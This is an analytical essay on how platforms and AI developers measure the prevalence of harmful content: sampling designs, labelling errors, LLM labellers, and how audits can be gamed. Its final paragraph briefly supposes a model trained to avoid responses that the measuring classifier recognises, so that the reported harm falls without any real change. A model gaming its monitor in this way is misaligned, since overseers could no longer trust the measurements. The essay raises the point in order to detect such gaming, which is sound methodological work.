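In its most recent figures, Meta reports that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the fall to language models closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but Meta announced in March that AI tools would also help to measure prevalence starting with this report, and the summary of the new figures doesn't specify who or what labelled the sample. If similar models remove content and label the sample, they may miss the same posts. A labeller that began to miss 29% of violations would produce the same fall even if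 what users saw hadn't changed.

Human labels may also become scarcer. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), Meta is reportedly moving more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year. A fall in prevalence like this one would be much easier to believe if a separate group of people labeled only the prevalence sample.

### What outside experts asked for

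In 2018 Facebook set up a group of outside experts, chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale University, to assess its metrics. The members were paid, according to Princeton SPIA (2019). The group found the prevalence metric reasonable and similar to the way law enforcement agencies measure crime. According to Plumb's summary in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, it also judged Facebook's checks on its reviewers to be well designed, "if executed as described".

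The experts couldn't test that condition. They spoke to Facebook's engineers and saw confidential breakdowns of the numbers, but they had no access to user data and didn't audit the data behind the metrics. A later assessment by the accounting firm EY, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), found the metrics for late 2021 fairly stated under the specified criteria. Such an assessment can show that a company followed its own procedure, but its reviewers could still be missing a third of the harm.

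The group's first recommendation was to publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that reasonable people disagree about some content, which makes errors hard to define. It also declined to check its reviewers' judgements against users' interpretations of the rules, saying that users often don't know or understand the rules.

Meta began publishing a global precision figure in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content that the company acted on. Two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements, so Meta can measure accuracy even though some content is ambiguous.

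Precision doesn't show how much harm Meta misses, and a company can raise its precision by removing only the clearest violations. In early 2025 Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems in the US and cut mistaken removals there by half. It cites this work as one reason for the increase in violent content on Facebook.

Outsiders can't calculate the missing recall from the other figures either. Meta measures precision per item and prevalence per view, but the formula linking them to recall requires a single unit. The experts had asked for prevalence by posts as well as by views. Facebook replied that this would need an entirely new labelling effort, since a sample based on views provides little information about posts that moderators remove before anyone sees them.

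### YouTube's Violative View Rate

YouTube's metric relies on human reviewers, and a classifier affects only the width of the interval around the estimate. According to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), YouTube divides views into four groups by the video's risk score, plus a fifth for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. It samples thousands of views a day and decides how many to take from each group based on violation rates over the previous 90 days. In the first quarter of 2021, the estimate was 0.18% of views, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

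Barnett also describes a hypothetical population similar to YouTube's that can be used to test the effect of evasion. Overall prevalence is 0.20%. The lowest-risk group has 80% of views and a violation rate of 0.05%, and it gets 2,098 of the day's 4,000 labels. Suppose producers double overall prevalence, and every additional violating video evades the classifier by getting the lowest risk score. The violation rate in that group rises to 0.30%, and the sample's estimate is still correct on average, at 0.40%. The standard error for one day grows from 0.054 to 0.102 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 0.02 points over a quarter. YouTube would therefore see the doubling clearly, even though the classifier missed all the additional violations.

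That result depends on the large number of labels in the lowest-risk group. Barnett notes that a sample of one would be enough for a group with no violations, but producers could then move into that group undetected.

Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review, which strongly endorses the method. Barnett had no access to the underlying data or code and didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews. If reviewers recognised only 70% of violations and never flagged acceptable content, a reported rate of 0.18% would mean a true rate of 0.26%. The review's conclusion also gives the rate as about 0.01%, but that figure is the margin of error, and the estimate in the review's table is 18 times as large.

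The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Elsewhere Google groups spam with scams and deceptive practices. If the exclusion covers that whole category, the rate doesn't measure scams. The rate also changes when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in 2025 to a stricter policy on gambling content.

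### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest has replaced most human labelling with language models, and has described its system in much more detail than the other two. Every day it draws a sample from the items that users viewed, giving item j the weight

w_j = C_j × (r_j + ε)

where C_j is its number of views, r_j is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps every weight above zero. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. If a_j is the item's probability of selection on each draw, the estimate is

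θ̂ = Σ (C_j Y_j / a_j) / Σ (C_j / a_j)

where both sums cover the sampled items. This is inverse-probability weighting applied to views.

In three policy areas, adding the risk scores to the weights raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. The same sample gives separate estimates by country, content age, or where on the site people saw the content.

Dobi and colleagues made simulated risk scores worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones, to check that a poor score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence, while the interval became 63% wider in the most severe case. Even in that case, harmful items scored 0.50 on average and harmless ones 0.29, but producers who optimize against the score could push harmful items well below the harmless average.

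Suppose disguised content gets 0.1% of views and its scores are a hundredth of the view-weighted average. With 10,000 labels a day, the sample would include one of these items about once every ten days. The estimate would miss all of this harm on most days, then jump by a percentage point when one appeared. An analyst might well dismiss that jump as an error. The constant ε offers little protection, because it is only one millionth in the simulations. Sampling by views alone would draw about ten of these items every day.

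Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence and intervals confidential, but its published settings allow a rough calculation of the interval widths. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% of the prevalence. By the paper's formula, each day's 95% interval would then extend about 7% to 9% of the prevalence on either side of the estimate. The formula assumes that errors are independent from day to day, and Dobi and colleagues call it a best case. They also report that labelling decisions and changes in topic often move the daily figure more than sampling error does.

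A label from the model costs about 95% less than one from a person. Each label takes about 3,000 input tokens for the policy instructions and 400 for an image, plus up to 100 output tokens for the answer. Labeling 100,000 single-image items would therefore take about 340 million input tokens before savings from caching.

The accuracy of these labels is now the main weakness. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample, and the company periodically retests the model on items labelled by policy experts. In one policy area, individual models' recall on the expert-labelled items ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. If the human's recall were 80%, switching from the best of these models to the worst would lower measured prevalence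 by about 21%, more than three times the change the system is built to detect. Pinterest therefore tries to keep each model's version fixed and tests every update.

Combining three model votes helped. In the same policy area, the panel's recall was 5.0 points below the single human reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower, so the human wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless test items. On ordinary content, that error rate would produce far more false positives than true cases of a rare harm. The test items must therefore be unusually difficult, and their error rates can't be used to correct the daily estimate. The human checks on the daily sample are much better for this because Pinterest draws the checked items from the same content with known probabilities.

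Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate by default. It uses the adjusted count when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. The false positive threshold is very hard to apply to the rarest harms. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, confirming that the false positive rate is below 0.01% would require the model to label about 30,000 random harmless items without a single error.

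Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, so producers can't test them by seeing what gets removed. But the models it tested are commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a producer could try an image on them directly, though without Pinterest's instructions. If the producer found a way to disguise the image from the models, the human checks would reveal it only if the disguise didn't fool people too.

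### What counts as accuracy under EU law

Because the Digital Services Act doesn't define the "indicators of accuracy" that it requires, a platform can choose among very different numbers. The table shows the choices in the running example if the platform removes everything its classifier flags. The last row assumes that 5% of people whose harmless items it removed appeal, and that they all win:

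| Possible meaning of accuracy | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Share of removals that are right (precision) | 28.8% | 16.8% |
| Share of harmful items removed (recall) | 80% | 40% |
| Share of removals not reversed on appeal | 96.4% | 95.8% |

If a platform published the first or last figure, that figure would barely change after producers learned to hide half of what the platform used to catch.

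Platforms already count appeals, but these counts don't give the precision of their removals, since many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more posts by mistake.

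Davy calls the accuracy information published under the Act so far essentially meaningless and sees little prospect of fixing it directly, because the legislation lists the required metrics. The largest platforms could still provide precision and recall in their yearly risk assessments, and approved researchers can request internal data. The internal data would be more useful for detecting adaptation, because researchers could label the unflagged items themselves.

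### Measuring harm through searches

People without access to a platform's records can run searches and count the harmful results. TrustLab, a company that has reported to the European Commission under its Code of Practice, hires people to search for sensitive topics and measures the harmful share of the top five results. This shows how easily a searcher comes across harmful content, which can be very different from that content's share of all views.

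Resnick, Wu and Park (2023) assessed such metrics in *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*. TrustLab paid for the work, but they kept the right to publish their findings. They warn that a platform could recognise the hired searchers, whose accounts do little except search, and show them less harmful content. It could also remove harmful content only from the results of the exact searches that TrustLab repeats. They suggest adding a few new searches on the same topics each time. If these return much more harmful content than the repeated ones, the platform may be preparing for the measurement. This test might well have exposed Meta's clean-up of the Ad Library, which began with the searches that people in Japan already used.

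Comparable results over time also require a fixed set of topics, and a platform that knows the topics can concentrate its cleanup on them. Resnick and colleagues don't think auditors can fully prevent this. Their best answer is to cover so many topics that cleaning up only those would still be real progress.

Changing the topics also creates bias. If an auditor adds topics because they currently return a lot of harmful content, the measured share will tend to fall afterwards, even if the platform does nothing. The assessment recommends choosing topics by popularity and adjusting the average, as a stock market index does when one company replaces another, so that adding a topic doesn't change the figure.

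It also works through a correction for labelling errors. In its example, half the results are harmful, but a reviewer who recognises 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest labels only 40% harmful. A calibration sample would show that 87.5% of the items labelled harmful really are, as are 25% of the others, and

0.40 × 0.875 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.50

These percentages, like an old precision figure, go out of date when prevalence changes. If the true share fell to 20% and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, the percentages would give an estimate of 39%, while the adjusted count would give 20%.

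Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) compares misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries. It argues that consistent results across two measurement periods confirm that the differences are structural and not noise. This consistency is good evidence against sampling noise, but an error that affects both periods in the same way would also produce it.

### Rates from AI developers

Developers' usage studies start from real conversations, which makes them more informative about everyday harm than tests on difficult prompts. But the rates are so low that tiny labelling errors matter. OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania is a good example. If a classifier with 80% sensitivity produced that figure, the corrected rate would be:

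| False positive rate | Corrected share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0125% |
| 0.005% | 0.006% |
| 0.01% | 0 |

So one false alarm in every 10,000 harmless messages would be enough to produce the whole figure.

Rates per user can be even more sensitive to false alarms. OpenAI's corresponding estimate was 0.07% of weekly users. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, a typical user sends 50 messages a week, and one flag is enough to count the user. False alarms would then make up about a tenth of the message rate, but they would affect 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07%. The effect would be smaller if false alarms tended to fall on the same people, or if someone checked the flagged conversations before counting them.

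The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations has a similar margin. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate could flag that many even if there were no real cases. Users' privacy also limits who can read the conversations to check the results.

Developers also control the traffic and the model, so they can prepare for these measurements more easily than a scammer can. If training teaches a model to avoid responses that the measuring classifier recognises, human labels on random conversations from before and after the training could show whether harm has actually fallen. This works only if the labellers can recognise the harm.
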